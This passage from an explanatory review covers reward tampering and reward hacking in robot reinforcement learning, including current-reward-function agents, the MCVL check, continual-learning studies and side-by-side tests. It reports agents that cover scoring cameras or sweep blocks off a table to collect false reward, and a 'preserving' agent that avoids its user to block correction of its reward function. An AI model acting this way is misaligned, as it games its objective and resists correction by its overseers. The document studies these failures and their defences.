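$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta_t)\right].$$

The two objectives differ only in one subscript. Overwriting the program changes $\Theta_{t+1}$ and later reward functions, but $\Theta_t$ is already fixed when the agent acts. If the block-moving robot overwrites its program and moves no blocks, the standard objective gives the plan 20 points and the new one gives it 0. Placing ten blocks in the box earns 10 points under both objectives.

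The agent must be able to apply the reward function to states it has only predicted. A planner with a hand-written reward function can already do this. Dreamer usually can't, and its reward predictor can learn to predict high rewards for tampering if tampering has earned the robot rewards in the past.

### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

A current-reward-function agent can change its aim partway through a task. It may push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to plan for such changes.

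A *preserving* agent takes into account that its future actions will follow whatever reward function is in force then. Correcting the reward function would make those actions work against its present aim, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. An *indifferent* agent plans as if it will always follow its present reward function, even though it will switch if the function changes. It therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a change.

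| Agent | Best behaviour in rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Preserving | Avoids the user and the weight tiles, and collects rocks |
| Indifferent | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The indifferent agent, which has no incentive to avoid the user, does well partly because the user stands on its direct route. If the user stood elsewhere, the agent would have no incentive to make a detour to find them.

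These results rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if people can read the function and treat the robot differently because of it.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings of the reward function itself.
- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.

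Under the first two assumptions, an indifferent agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. All three assumptions are needed to ensure that a preserving agent's only such goal is to keep the function unchanged.

Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot wants to change its reward so that it opens a drawer more slowly. A preserving robot has a reason to avoid the update, but also a reason to protect its program from accidental damage. An indifferent robot has neither reason. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether accepting updates or protecting the program matters more. They also suggest that Q-learning may naturally be indifferent, whereas some versions of SARSA, which updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, may be preserving.

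Another design treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward that the agent cannot change. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the feedback is reliable. However, the designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake in this specification can make the agent ignore a valid correction. The agent may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

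### A version without planning

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments with a model-free version of the objective, although its reference to predicted states suggests a planner. In their variant of the grid, the agent is at first correctly rewarded for diamonds. It can push a word to change the reward so that it is rewarded for rocks instead, and there are more rocks than diamonds.

The model-free current-reward-function agent learns one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks. The current reward function determines which one it maximises. Pushing the word doesn't bring more diamonds, so doing so has no benefit under the value function the agent is using. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, but the current-reward-function agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

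Both kinds of learner can therefore use this safeguard, though Everitt and colleagues expect it to be harder to add to model-free ones. A planner only has to rescore its predictions, while a model-free learner needs a separate value function for each possible reward function. Two are enough in the rocks and diamonds example, but a robot whose reward comes from a large network could face too many possible reward functions to learn a value function for each.

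### When the inputs are false

Scoring outcomes with today's reward function instead of tomorrow's doesn't stop a robot from covering its camera. The function counts blocks that have left the camera's view, so either version will count all 20 blocks if the lens is covered.

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of its raw observations. After covering the lens, a robot with a good world model would still estimate that the blocks are on the table. The comparison table shows the three ways of scoring, assuming that the robot's estimates are right and that the program counts the blocks that are no longer on the table.

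| Plan | Future reward function, camera image | Today's reward function, camera image | Today's reward function, estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place ten blocks in the box | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overwrite the program | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sweep fourteen blocks off the table | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Sweeping still wins under the last method, because neither safeguard corrects a reward that counts the wrong thing.

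Using the estimated state also makes the reward depend on the world model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no instrumental goal to change its model if it is indifferent to such changes, its reward function is fixed and the model is private. The reward function must still interpret the estimates correctly, and the robot's observations must sometimes show whether the task is done. They can't show this if no sensor covers the inside of the box.

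The incentive to tamper also depends on how the cameras are arranged. A robot that uses the scoring camera to find its way loses its own view if it covers that camera. Another camera on the robot's wrist strengthens the incentive, because the robot can then cover the scoring camera and keep working.

### Learned values and the reward signal

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a model-based agent is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. He considers agents that cannot apply the true reward function to imagined futures, so they learn a reward model and a value function from experience and choose the plans that these rate highest. The actual reward only corrects the estimates afterwards. The agent therefore pursues whatever its learned values favour, which may be putting blocks in a box rather than increasing a number in a computer's memory.

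Byrnes gives reasons why the reward signal itself may never acquire much value. If learning gives credit mainly to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to receive much of it. Whatever first gets credit for a reward also tends to keep it. Suppose the robot has learned that a block in the box is worth 1. The next block earns 1, so the prediction error is zero and no values change. If the world model later learns to represent the memory cell that stores the reward, that cell gains no value, because the block already accounts for the reward.

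Byrnes does not rule out tampering. He expects that an agent may come to value its reward signal alongside other things, and he advises against controlling a robot with a remote reward button. He also expects an agent that understands its own training to sabotage, by default, the process that updates its values. Such an agent resembles the preserving agent. Everitt and colleagues count blocking an update to the reward function as tampering.

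A commenter on the essay objects that engineers can design planners specifically to maximise reward. Meser and colleagues' humanoid planner, for example, applied the reward function directly to simulated futures. Byrnes assumes that the robot does not use such a planner, so the argument covers only some model-based robots.

Another difficulty is that tampering usually gives more reward than the robot expects. If the robot expects 10 for its usual work and covering the camera gives 20, the prediction error of 10 raises the learned value of covering the camera. The robot keeps crediting earlier explanations for the reward only while they predict it correctly, so the argument is strongest before the robot first tampers. Even then, a reward model trained on pictures of cleared tables might give a high score to the image from a covered lens.

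The distinction between reward and learned aims also applies to model-free methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, as *Reward is not the optimization target* discusses. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Engineers could test this by letting the block-moving robot choose between covering the camera and filling the box while the scoring system is off.

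If learning from a flawed reward gradually makes the robot's values flawed too, its designers could stop the updates at some point. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explores this idea but offers no neat solution, since values that stop changing too early may also be wrong.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, make this decision separately for each new experience. Their method, MCVL, adds a check to a model-free learner such as Double DQN or TD3, an actor-critic method. It also trains a reward model, starting with data that contains no reward hacking. When a new transition brings a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the check runs as follows:

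1. The algorithm copies the learner and trains the copy on the replay buffer for a set number of updates.
2. It trains a second copy in the same way, but adds the new transition.
3. It runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps in a model of the environment and scores them with the present reward model $\hat{R}$ and critic $Q$:

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n).$$

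4. It stores the transition only if the second policy scores at least as high as the first on average. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The copies need many updates, between 500 and 7,500 in the grid experiments, because a single update barely changes the policy. By the time a series of single updates had changed it, the critic and the reward model would already give the new behaviour high scores.

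Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grids and on three simulated bodies: an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a running cheetah. Each environment contained a source of false reward. They compared MCVL with an agent trained on the true reward, running each ten times. They also tried a simpler defence, which freezes the reward model after its initial training and trains the agent on its predictions without any check.

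| Environment | Source of false reward | Did the frozen reward model match training on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays +5 | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut whose penalty depends on a supervisor's presence | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that makes rocks pay +10 | Yes |
| Arm (Reacher) | A hidden spot that pays +50 if the arm stays there for 15 steps | Yes |
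| Ant | A sensor fault that rewards hard impacts at speed | Yes |
| Cheetah | A sensor fault that rewards a lowered front at speed | Yes |

MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven, while the ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. The arm trained with TD3 found the hidden spot when its target happened to lie there, and MCVL rejected those transitions.

The frozen reward model did equally well in five environments, so much of the protection came from the clean initial data. The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where learning from the frozen model led to reward hacking. In Tomato Watering, the check used a supplied model of the environment that the bucket could not distort. A real robot would need some other source of that information.

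MCVL also depends on the accuracy of its own return estimates. If the estimates for both policies are within $\epsilon$ of the true returns, the method is certain to reject a transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But if the reward model already assigns a high reward to exploiting a loophole, the check will not catch it. For example, a reward model that has learned to count missing blocks would predict a high reward for sweeping, and the observed reward would match the prediction, so the check would not run. Without initial training on clean data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving.

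Although the underlying learner is model-free, the check needs a model to predict how each policy would behave. Opryshko and colleagues used a learned model only in Box Moving, where it worked as well as the true dynamics. All the other tests used the true dynamics, which aren't available on a physical robot. On the simulated bodies, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as TD3 alone.

### How much robots have tested this

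None of these experiments used a physical robot. The current-reward-function agent ran only on a grid, and MCVL's most robot-like tests used simulated bodies. Luo and colleagues' trials on the Franka arm measured ordinary reward hacking, not tampering.

Learners do tamper when simulated tasks make it easy. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents learned to get through a locked door on a grid with the help of extra rewards designed by an automated search. They solved the task in all 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when the researchers added a free reset action that gave a shortcut to the extra rewards. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied rewards that work like hunger, which an agent can satisfy up to a limit. Agents tampered in all 20 runs of each of four baseline set-ups. Where the researchers calculated the best policy, it tampered only once or twice and then reached the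 goal.

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents mostly could not seriously tamper with their rewards. Rewriting a reward program takes considerable skill, but a robot arm can block a camera by moving in front of it. A physical test could therefore start with an arm within reach of the camera that scores it, and a second camera, out of reach, to record whether the arm did the task.

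## What changes when the robot keeps learning

A robot's working conditions rarely stay the same as its training conditions. Its joints wear, its owner moves the furniture, and its designers give it new tasks. Learning from new experience can correct many of the errors these changes cause, but it can also overwrite earlier corrections, and it does not fix a flawed reward.

### How a model and a critic go out of date

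Suppose a robot arm has learned to open a kitchen drawer, and then damp swells the wooden runners. Each pull used to move the drawer 25 millimetres, but now half the pulls don't move it at all.

A dynamics model trained before the damp still predicts that the drawer will move 25 millimetres every time. When the drawer sticks, the next camera image shows that the prediction was wrong, usually within a tenth of a second. This happens whether or not the attempt earns any reward, and the new image is the training example needed to correct the model.

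A model-free learner's critic doesn't predict the drawer's position. It goes out of date because its values depend on dynamics that no longer hold. The sign of this is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the critic's estimate for a state and the target computed from what happened next. If the critic was right before the change, and each action still earns the same immediate reward, the average error afterwards is

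$$\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[V(s')]\right).$$

Suppose holding the handle has a value of 0.60, a successful pull leads to a state worth 0.606, and the discount factor is 0.99. A stuck pull gives a target of 0.594, so the error is only −0.006, and the average over all pulls is −0.003. Ordinary noise in the critic can easily hide an error this small. States earlier in the attempt, such as reaching for the handle, have no average error at first, although their values are now too high as well. Their values fall only as the correction spreads back from later states.

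One advantage of the temporal-difference error is that it ignores changes that don't matter. If someone repaints the kitchen wall, a model that predicts images will make large errors, but the value of holding the handle stays the same.

The problem takes even longer to detect from a falling return. If the arm's success rate were still 90 per cent, it would succeed six or fewer times in only about one in eighty sets of ten attempts. Ten attempts can therefore be enough to detect a fall to 60 per cent, but detecting a fall to 85 per cent would take well over a hundred.

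The speed of the repair also differs. A planner benefits as soon as its model improves, while policies and critics need further training, which for a model-free learner means more real attempts. Old data slows all of them. If a replay buffer holds 9,000 transitions from before the damp and 1,000 from after it, nine in ten training samples still show the drawer as it was. These comparisons are inferred from how the algorithms update, not measured.

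### Retraining when predictions fail

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used prediction errors to decide when a robot should resume learning. They trained DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, until it stopped improving. Then, while the robot worked, its world model kept predicting the observations and rewards of the next 15 steps, and the software compared these predictions with what happened. Training resumed if the average error for either observations or rewards moved more than three standard deviations from its recent mean.

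The new training used only data from after the change. The software stopped training once the reward, prediction errors and several internal measures of learning had settled.

| Robot | Change | Until behaviour stabilised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, simulated | A random joint loses half its gear ratio | Under 10,000 steps, about 2 minutes | Walks again, with occasional trips |
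| ANYmal, a four-legged robot, simulated | Three motors in one hind leg keep a third of their speed | About 5,000 steps, 4 minutes | Walks steadily again |
| Model car, physical | Moves from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps, 8 minutes | Reaches its simulated reward after about 40,000 steps |
| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels reduce grip | About 10,000 steps | Drives more slowly, for slightly less reward |

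The first row is an average over ten runs and the second over nine. Domberg and Schildbach also show an ANYmal run in which the measures never settled and the software eventually ended the attempt. They didn't test a model-free learner, so the experiment shows how quickly one model-based method can recover, but not whether it recovers faster than a model-free one.

The socks exposed a weakness in the detector. The car began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average observation error barely rose. The error in the car's rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging it with the errors in other variables hid the peak. Prediction error is therefore a fast signal only if the software monitors the right predictions. The drop in reward was more obvious here, although a sparser reward might have taken much longer to fall.

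The detector would probably also miss an improvement, such as someone taking the socks off again. The car has learned to corner slowly, and at low speed it moves much the same with or without socks, so its predictions remain accurate. The model still predicts a spin at high speed, so the car never drives fast enough to collect the data that would correct this prediction. This pessimistic error can last indefinitely, and a critic that undervalues fast cornering could preserve it in the same way. Domberg and Schildbach did not test this case.

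### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network that learns tasks one after another, training only on the latest one, usually loses its ability to do the earlier ones. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because all the tasks share the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to fit the current data without protecting older skills. Zuffer and colleagues describe a dilemma between stability (keeping what the network has learned) and plasticity (being able to learn something new).

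Policies, critics and dynamics models can all forget, but the knowledge in a dynamics model is easier to share between tasks. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* that a value function or policy depends on the reward for a particular task.

*Loss of plasticity* is a separate problem, in which a network that has trained on many tasks becomes worse at learning the next one. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) saw it in a planner called TD-MPC, in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the planner on several tasks in turn, then gave it new tasks that combined the old ones. After 20 practice episodes, the planner that kept its world model from the earlier tasks scored higher on seven of eight simulated walking and running tasks than one that started with a new model. With longer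 training, it generally did worse.

The usual remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes stored data from old tasks into the training for new ones. Zuffer and colleagues note that the storage grows with every task and that keeping the data can raise privacy concerns. A household robot's recordings, for example, may show the inside of people's homes. Replay also requires the old data to still be correct, which it won't be if the robot's body has changed.

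### How a forgotten error comes back

A model that keeps learning can forget corrections to its earlier errors. When the robot with the twenty blocks jammed its gripper, its model learned from the failure and stopped predicting that the scoop would work. If the robot then spends a month opening drawers and the model trains only on drawer data, nothing in that data preserves the correction. The model may go back to predicting that the scoop will work, and when the robot returns to the blocks, its planner may choose the scoop again.

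Sun and colleagues measured the first part of this process. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal in each of four rooms in turn, then mapped the accuracy of its world model over the whole grid. With ordinary training, the model was accurate only around the latest task and had lost almost everything it had learned about the earlier rooms. They did not test whether a planner exploited the forgotten rooms, so that step is inferred. It fits the evidence that planners tend to select behaviour the model overrates, since forgetting adds errors that a planner could exploit. An uncertainty penalty would help only if the models in the ensemble forgot in different ways.

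A model-free learner can also forget that an action fails if its critic's estimate of that action's value drifts upwards while the robot works on something else. In both cases, trying the action again would correct the error, but the robot would fail again in the process.

### Two ways to preserve a world model

Sun and colleagues' method, DRAGO, preserves old knowledge without storing old data. Before each new task, it saves a copy of the world model. A second network generates examples that resemble the states and actions from earlier tasks. The saved copy predicts what follows each example, and the new model trains on these predictions along with the new data.

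DRAGO also trains a second policy to go back to places the robot is forgetting. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the saved model's error on a real transition and $e_{\text{new}}$ the current model's error. The second policy's reward simplifies to

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e_{\text{old}}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+e_{\text{new}}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a transition earns a reward of 0.41 if the saved model predicts it with an error of 0.1 and the current model with an error of 1. If both errors are 0.1, it earns nothing. The policy therefore visits places that the saved model predicts well but the current model no longer does, and it collects real data there.

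After 20 practice episodes on the new walking and running tasks, DRAGO scored highest on six of the eight and came close to a method that penalises changes to important weights on the other two. When a simulated cheetah had to switch from jumping to running backwards, DRAGO scored 332, compared with 74 for ordinary continued training and 45 for training from scratch. DRAGO reduced the loss of plasticity but did not remove it, since a model trained from scratch still did best on one task with longer training. All the experiments were simulated, and none included a model-free learner.

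Liu and colleagues avoid forgetting by replacing the neural network with a form of linear regression. Their model turns each state and action into a long list of fixed features $\phi$, most of them zero, and predicts the change in state, $y$, as a weighted sum of these features. The best weights for all the data so far are

$$W = \left(A + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} B, \qquad A = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi_i y_i^\top,$$

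where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours small weights. $A$ and $B$ are running totals, so the robot can add each transition to them and then delete it. Every transition counts equally however old it is, and a new task cannot push out an old one. To save time, each update recalculates only the weights whose features were active.

They tested this on a simulated arm surrounded by six tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button. The planners used the learned model and received the correct reward function for each task. They also tested SAC, the model-free actor-critic method. In the table, the shortfall is 100 per cent minus the robot's average success rate on the task it was learning at the time.

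| Learner | Data from old tasks | Success on all six tasks at the end | Shortfall while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 0.7% | 67.7% |
| SAC | A limited sample | 37.3% | 78.0% |
| SAC | All of it | 41.5% | 77.6% |
| Planner with a neural network | None | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Planner with a neural network | A limited sample | 61.8% | 30.8% |
| Planner with a neural network | All of it | 73.1% | 31.0% |
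| Planner with the regression model | Running totals only | 72.9% | 27.6% |

SAC finished far behind the planners even when it kept all its data, so forgetting explains only part of the gap. It was also slow to learn each task, and the methods that helped it remember made it slower. The planners could apply a new task's reward to predictions from a model they already had. But because Liu and colleagues supplied correct rewards, the test measures how well the learners cope with new tasks and does not measure how they would exploit a wrong reward.

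They also prove that the regression model's total prediction error stays close to that of the best fixed weights. One of their assumptions holds in practice if new data stays close to data the robot has already seen. A planner that searches for unusual behaviour may produce data far from this, so the proof does not rule out exploitation.

### When remembering is a mistake

DRAGO and the regression model both assume that the dynamics stay the same while the tasks change. If the robot's body changes, they preserve knowledge that has become false. Suppose the regression model has seen 900 pulls that each moved the drawer 25 millimetres, then 100 pulls on swollen runners that each moved it 15 millimetres. For identical pulls, it predicts roughly the average, which is 24 millimetres. After 900 pulls on the swollen runners, it would still predict 20 millimetres. DRAGO's saved model would keep generating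 examples of how the drawer moved before the runners swelled.

Domberg and Schildbach instead discarded all experience from before the change. They argue that a car that kept training on old experience might keep taking corners too fast after it lost grip. But their method is not designed to retain what the robot knew, so the robot may have to learn it again if the old conditions return.

A robot in a home would need to keep its knowledge of tasks it hasn't done for a while but discard outdated knowledge of its own body. The robot can have trouble distinguishing a return to an old task from a change in its body, because its model starts to make errors in both cases. Repeating a familiar action in a familiar place could help. If the arm repeats a pull it has made hundreds of times and the drawer now moves less, the dynamics have probably changed. None of these studies tested such a check.

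### Rehearsing old tasks in imagination

Two systems from October 2026 use a world model to preserve the robot's behaviour. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that turns random noise into motions and keep its weights fixed. A small network, the steering module, learns to choose noise that produces better motions.

Reinforcement learning trains a new steering module for each new task. Meanwhile, the world model, which also stays frozen, generates imagined rollouts of earlier tasks from stored first images. A penalty keeps the new module's choices on these rollouts close to those of the previous module. The robot therefore rehearses old tasks without physically repeating them or storing whole attempts.

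Tharwat and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in each of two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, the robot learned entirely inside the world model. On LIBERO, the world model was too inaccurate for that, so the steering module learned with model-free SAC in the simulator and used the world model only for rehearsal. The table gives average success over all eight tasks after training on the last one.

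| Method | CALVIN | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.7% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning through small added weights | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| Steering without rehearsal | 63.6% | 16.9% |
| Steering with stored attempts | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| *Dream to Remember* | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| A separate steering module for each task | 81.8% | 91.3% |

On LIBERO, the model-free learner without rehearsal lost an average of 78 percentage points on each task after learning it. Rehearsing stored attempts prevented most of this loss about as well as rehearsing imagined ones, so a world model isn't essential for remembering earlier tasks. The world model did reduce storage, to about 400 images from about 59,000.

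The experiment also supports training each module from scratch. When each module started from the previous module's weights, final success was about eight points lower on both benchmarks. Tharwat and colleagues attribute the difference to lost plasticity.

On a physical Franka arm, the method learned three tasks in sequence inside the world model. At the end, the arm's average success rate was 30 percentage points above the original policy's, compared with 15 points above it without rehearsal. Each task had 20 attempts, so the 15-point gap between the two results is about nine successes in 60.

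The LIBERO result shows that a world model can be useful while being quite wrong. In a test of the model's accuracy, simple imitation policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 74.9 per cent of attempts at the new tasks, while those trained on the model's versions of the demonstrations succeeded in 19.6 per cent. An optimiser searching such a model for high rewards would probably have exploited its errors. Rehearsal involves no such search and needs only roughly the right situations in which to compare two modules, so the model's errors have much less influence on what the robot does.

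### Convincing videos from a model that has forgotten

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot policy that generates both a video of what will happen and the actions to bring it about. The policy learns by imitation, so it has no reward to exploit. After each task, it generates 40 new examples of that task from the instruction alone, for use in later training.

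The raw examples continued with aimless motion after the task was done, and their actions drifted from what the video showed. A vision-language model therefore cuts each example off when the task is complete. A simulator containing only the robot then checks whether the actions would move the arm as in the video, and the 20 most consistent examples go into the training data.

On LIBERO, average success at the end of a sequence was 12.5 per cent without replay, 70.4 per cent when replaying the raw examples, 92.7 per cent with the corrected examples and 94.6 per cent with real demonstrations. On five sandwich-making tasks, a physical robot completed an average of 28.5 per cent of the steps without replay, 89.5 per cent with corrected examples and 91.8 per cent with real demonstrations.

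Fang and colleagues also measured what the model forgets. After just one new task, its ability to choose the right actions for a real video of an old task fell to 8 per cent of its original level. When predicting the video from real actions, it retained 78 per cent of its original score for image similarity. The model could still generate a fluent video of the old task, but the robot failed when it carried out the accompanying actions.

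Such a video shows a hallucinated success caused by forgetting. A reward model that scored only the images would score it as a success, and a person might too. A robot practising by reinforcement learning in a model that generates such videos could be rewarded for actions that no longer work, although Fang and colleagues did not test this. Their consistency check reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a separate test, the actions completed the task in 82.5 per cent of the most consistent fifth of examples and 41.2 per cent of the least consistent fifth.

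### What frozen rewards preserve

On CALVIN and the Franka arm, *Dream to Remember* takes its rewards from a separate success classifier for each task. These classifiers stay frozen, as does the world model, and the robot's real attempts serve only for evaluation, so failures during deployment cannot correct the classifiers or the world model.

The classifiers learned from demonstrations alone. States after the task was complete served as examples of success, and other states from the same demonstrations as examples of failure. Liang and colleagues noted that such classifiers can reliably reject only the kinds of failure their examples cover, and demonstrations contain few failures.

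The reward rule may also have a loophole. The robot earns 1 for every imagined step that the classifier labels as solved, and the rollout ends when the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9. Because there are two labels, a step needs a confidence of only 0.5 to count as solved. If ending the rollout brings no further reward, a robot that hovers at a confidence of 0.7 for ten steps earns about 10, while one that goes straight to 0.95 earns 1. Tharwat and colleagues don't report such hovering, and a second penalty, which keeps the robot's motions close to the original policy's, would discourage it.

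They did find that this penalty matters. When they made it ten times weaker in a task where the robot had to switch off a light bulb, the robot performed poorly outside the world model. They list shortcut learning, model exploitation and reward hacking as possible causes, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Judging from the design, rehearsal would preserve exploits as well as skills. It compares each new module with the previous one and uses no reward, so if one module learned to hover, later modules would too. Correcting the classifier later would not be enough to change this. Engineers would also have to make the flawed task the current one again and stop rehearsing the old behaviour. The gains on the physical arm show that the classifiers and the model were good enough for those three tasks.

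Freezing the classifier and the world model also has a benefit. Their flaws stay the same, so engineers can test them before deployment and know that the results will still apply later. The results stop applying if the robot's surroundings change, because the frozen parts cannot adapt.

### How a reward flaw develops

None of these continual-learning studies followed a reward hack over time. The nearest measurement comes from Luo and colleagues' cabinet experiment, in which the arm opened the wrong drawer more and more often as training moved it away from its starting policy. Any claim about what would happen over a longer period is an inference.

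New data can correct the dynamics model but does not change a fixed reward, so a robot that earns reward by sweeping blocks off a table has no incentive to stop.

Continued training can also remove a safeguard. The reweighting formula from the cabinet experiment limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. If each new round of training uses the latest policy as its starting point, the limit moves along with the policy. After $n$ rounds with the same reward, the formula gives

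$$\pi_n(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{n r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Ten cautious rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the restraint. The table applies this to the cabinet experiment, with $\beta = 0.5$ as before and the average scores of 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.18 for other failures. The last column shows the results if the wrong drawer scored 0.67 instead.

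| Rounds | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures | Wrong drawer, if it scored 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% | 14% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 73% |

An exploit that spreads early in training can later decline. While most attempts are fumbles, opening the wrong drawer scores above average and becomes more common. Once the fumbles are gone, only the intended behaviour is left to compare it with, and a small difference in score determines which of the two becomes more common. If opening the wrong drawer scores 0.67, it replaces the intended behaviour, but if it scores 0.61, it slowly declines, although it is still more common after 20 rounds than at the start. The calculation assumes that the scores stay fixed and that the robot discovers no new behaviour, but a robot that learns for months is likely to discover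 some.

A change in the robot's surroundings can also make a previously harmless flaw in the reward function harmful. Suppose the arm earns its reward when the drawer has moved 20 centimetres. A gentle pull succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a violent jerk, which damages the runners, succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The gentle pull earns more reward on average, as the designers want. Then the runners swell, and the success rates fall to 50 per cent for the gentle pull and 85 per cent for the jerk. The jerk now earns more reward on average, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

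Switching would then earn either kind of learner more reward. A planner with an up-to-date model might switch within a few attempts, and a model-free learner might switch once its values had updated. A system like Domberg and Schildbach's would detect the fall in reward and retrain, raising the reward from 0.50 to 0.85 per attempt, which would be a successful recovery by its own measures. An automatic test for recovery therefore needs to measure something the reward leaves out, such as the force on the handle.

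### Updating the reward from human feedback

Designers can keep correcting the reward by asking people to judge the robot's behaviour and retraining a reward model on their answers. Their judgments supply information that the robot's own experience lacks. They are most useful when they cover recent behaviour, since the policy may have moved away from the behaviour in the original examples.

Feedback on randomly chosen attempts tends to arrive late, because a reviewer can easily miss an exploit that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts. The exploit is easier to notice at 37 per cent, the peak in the table's first scenario, but by then the robot has already learned it.

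A planner can apply a corrected reward immediately, as Meser and colleagues' humanoid did. Liu and colleagues' planners likewise switched rewards each time the task changed. But if a planner relies on a critic to estimate rewards beyond its planning horizon, the correction doesn't take full effect until the critic has learned the new reward.

The longer a misspecified objective goes uncorrected, the harder the correction becomes, because the robot keeps forgetting. After a month of sweeping blocks off a table, a model-free learner may have forgotten how to place them in a box. A world model may have become inaccurate about careful placement, which gives a planner new errors to exploit. Stored examples of the intended behaviour would protect against this, provided the robot's body hasn't changed too much since they were recorded.

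The reward model can also forget. If it trains only on the newest judgements, it may lose what it learned from older ones and reopen a loophole that people had already closed. A simple form of replay is to keep the old judgements and mix them into each update. The labels take up little space, although the recordings they refer to take up more. Some old judgements will become outdated, however. An owner who now keeps glasses in a drawer, for example, no longer wants it opened as quickly as before, so designers need to know which judgements still reflect what the owner wants.

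Each update to the reward model also makes rewards from before and after it hard to compare. If the average reward rises, the robot may have improved, or the new model may give higher scores for the same behavior. Engineers can distinguish these effects by scoring the same old recordings with both versions of the model and by having people check a sample of new attempts.

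## What side-by-side tests show

Researchers usually compare model-free and model-based learners by giving them the same amount of real experience and measuring how often the robot then succeeds. Model-based learners have done better in most recent tests. These tests measure how efficiently a robot uses its data, not how readily it exploits an error in its reward.

### The same learning rule in two places

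Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, ran one of the clearest of these comparisons, first released in February 2026. They took vision-language-action models that had learned by imitation and trained them further on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark for robot arms. All the methods they compared used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a learning rule that needs no critic. The robot makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward $R_i$ relative to the group:

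$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

In direct GRPO, which is model-free, the robot makes its attempts in the LIBERO simulator. WMPO, Zhu and colleagues' method, which scores imagined videos with a success classifier, trains a video model on simulator attempts and then applies GRPO to attempts inside that model. WoVR does the same but adds protection against hallucinated success.

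One protection is to start some imagined rollouts just before the point where the robot tends to fail. If an arm usually misses its grasp halfway through a task, the video model receives the recorded images leading up to the grasp and predicts what follows. This resembles MBPO's short rollouts from recorded states, except that engineers choose a starting point for each task.

The other protection is to retrain the video model as the policy changes. WoVR first trains the model on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, then improves the policy inside the model. The improved policy makes 1,000 new attempts in the simulator, and WoVR retrains the model on them before imagined practice resumes.

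Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 simulator attempts for each of four sets of ten tasks. They compared the methods starting from a weak policy, trained on one demonstration per task, and from a stronger one, trained on the full set of demonstrations.

| Method | Weak start, all tasks | Weak start, long tasks only | Strong start, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% | 13.8% | 88.1% |
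| Direct GRPO | 44.6% | 14.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% | 92.4% |
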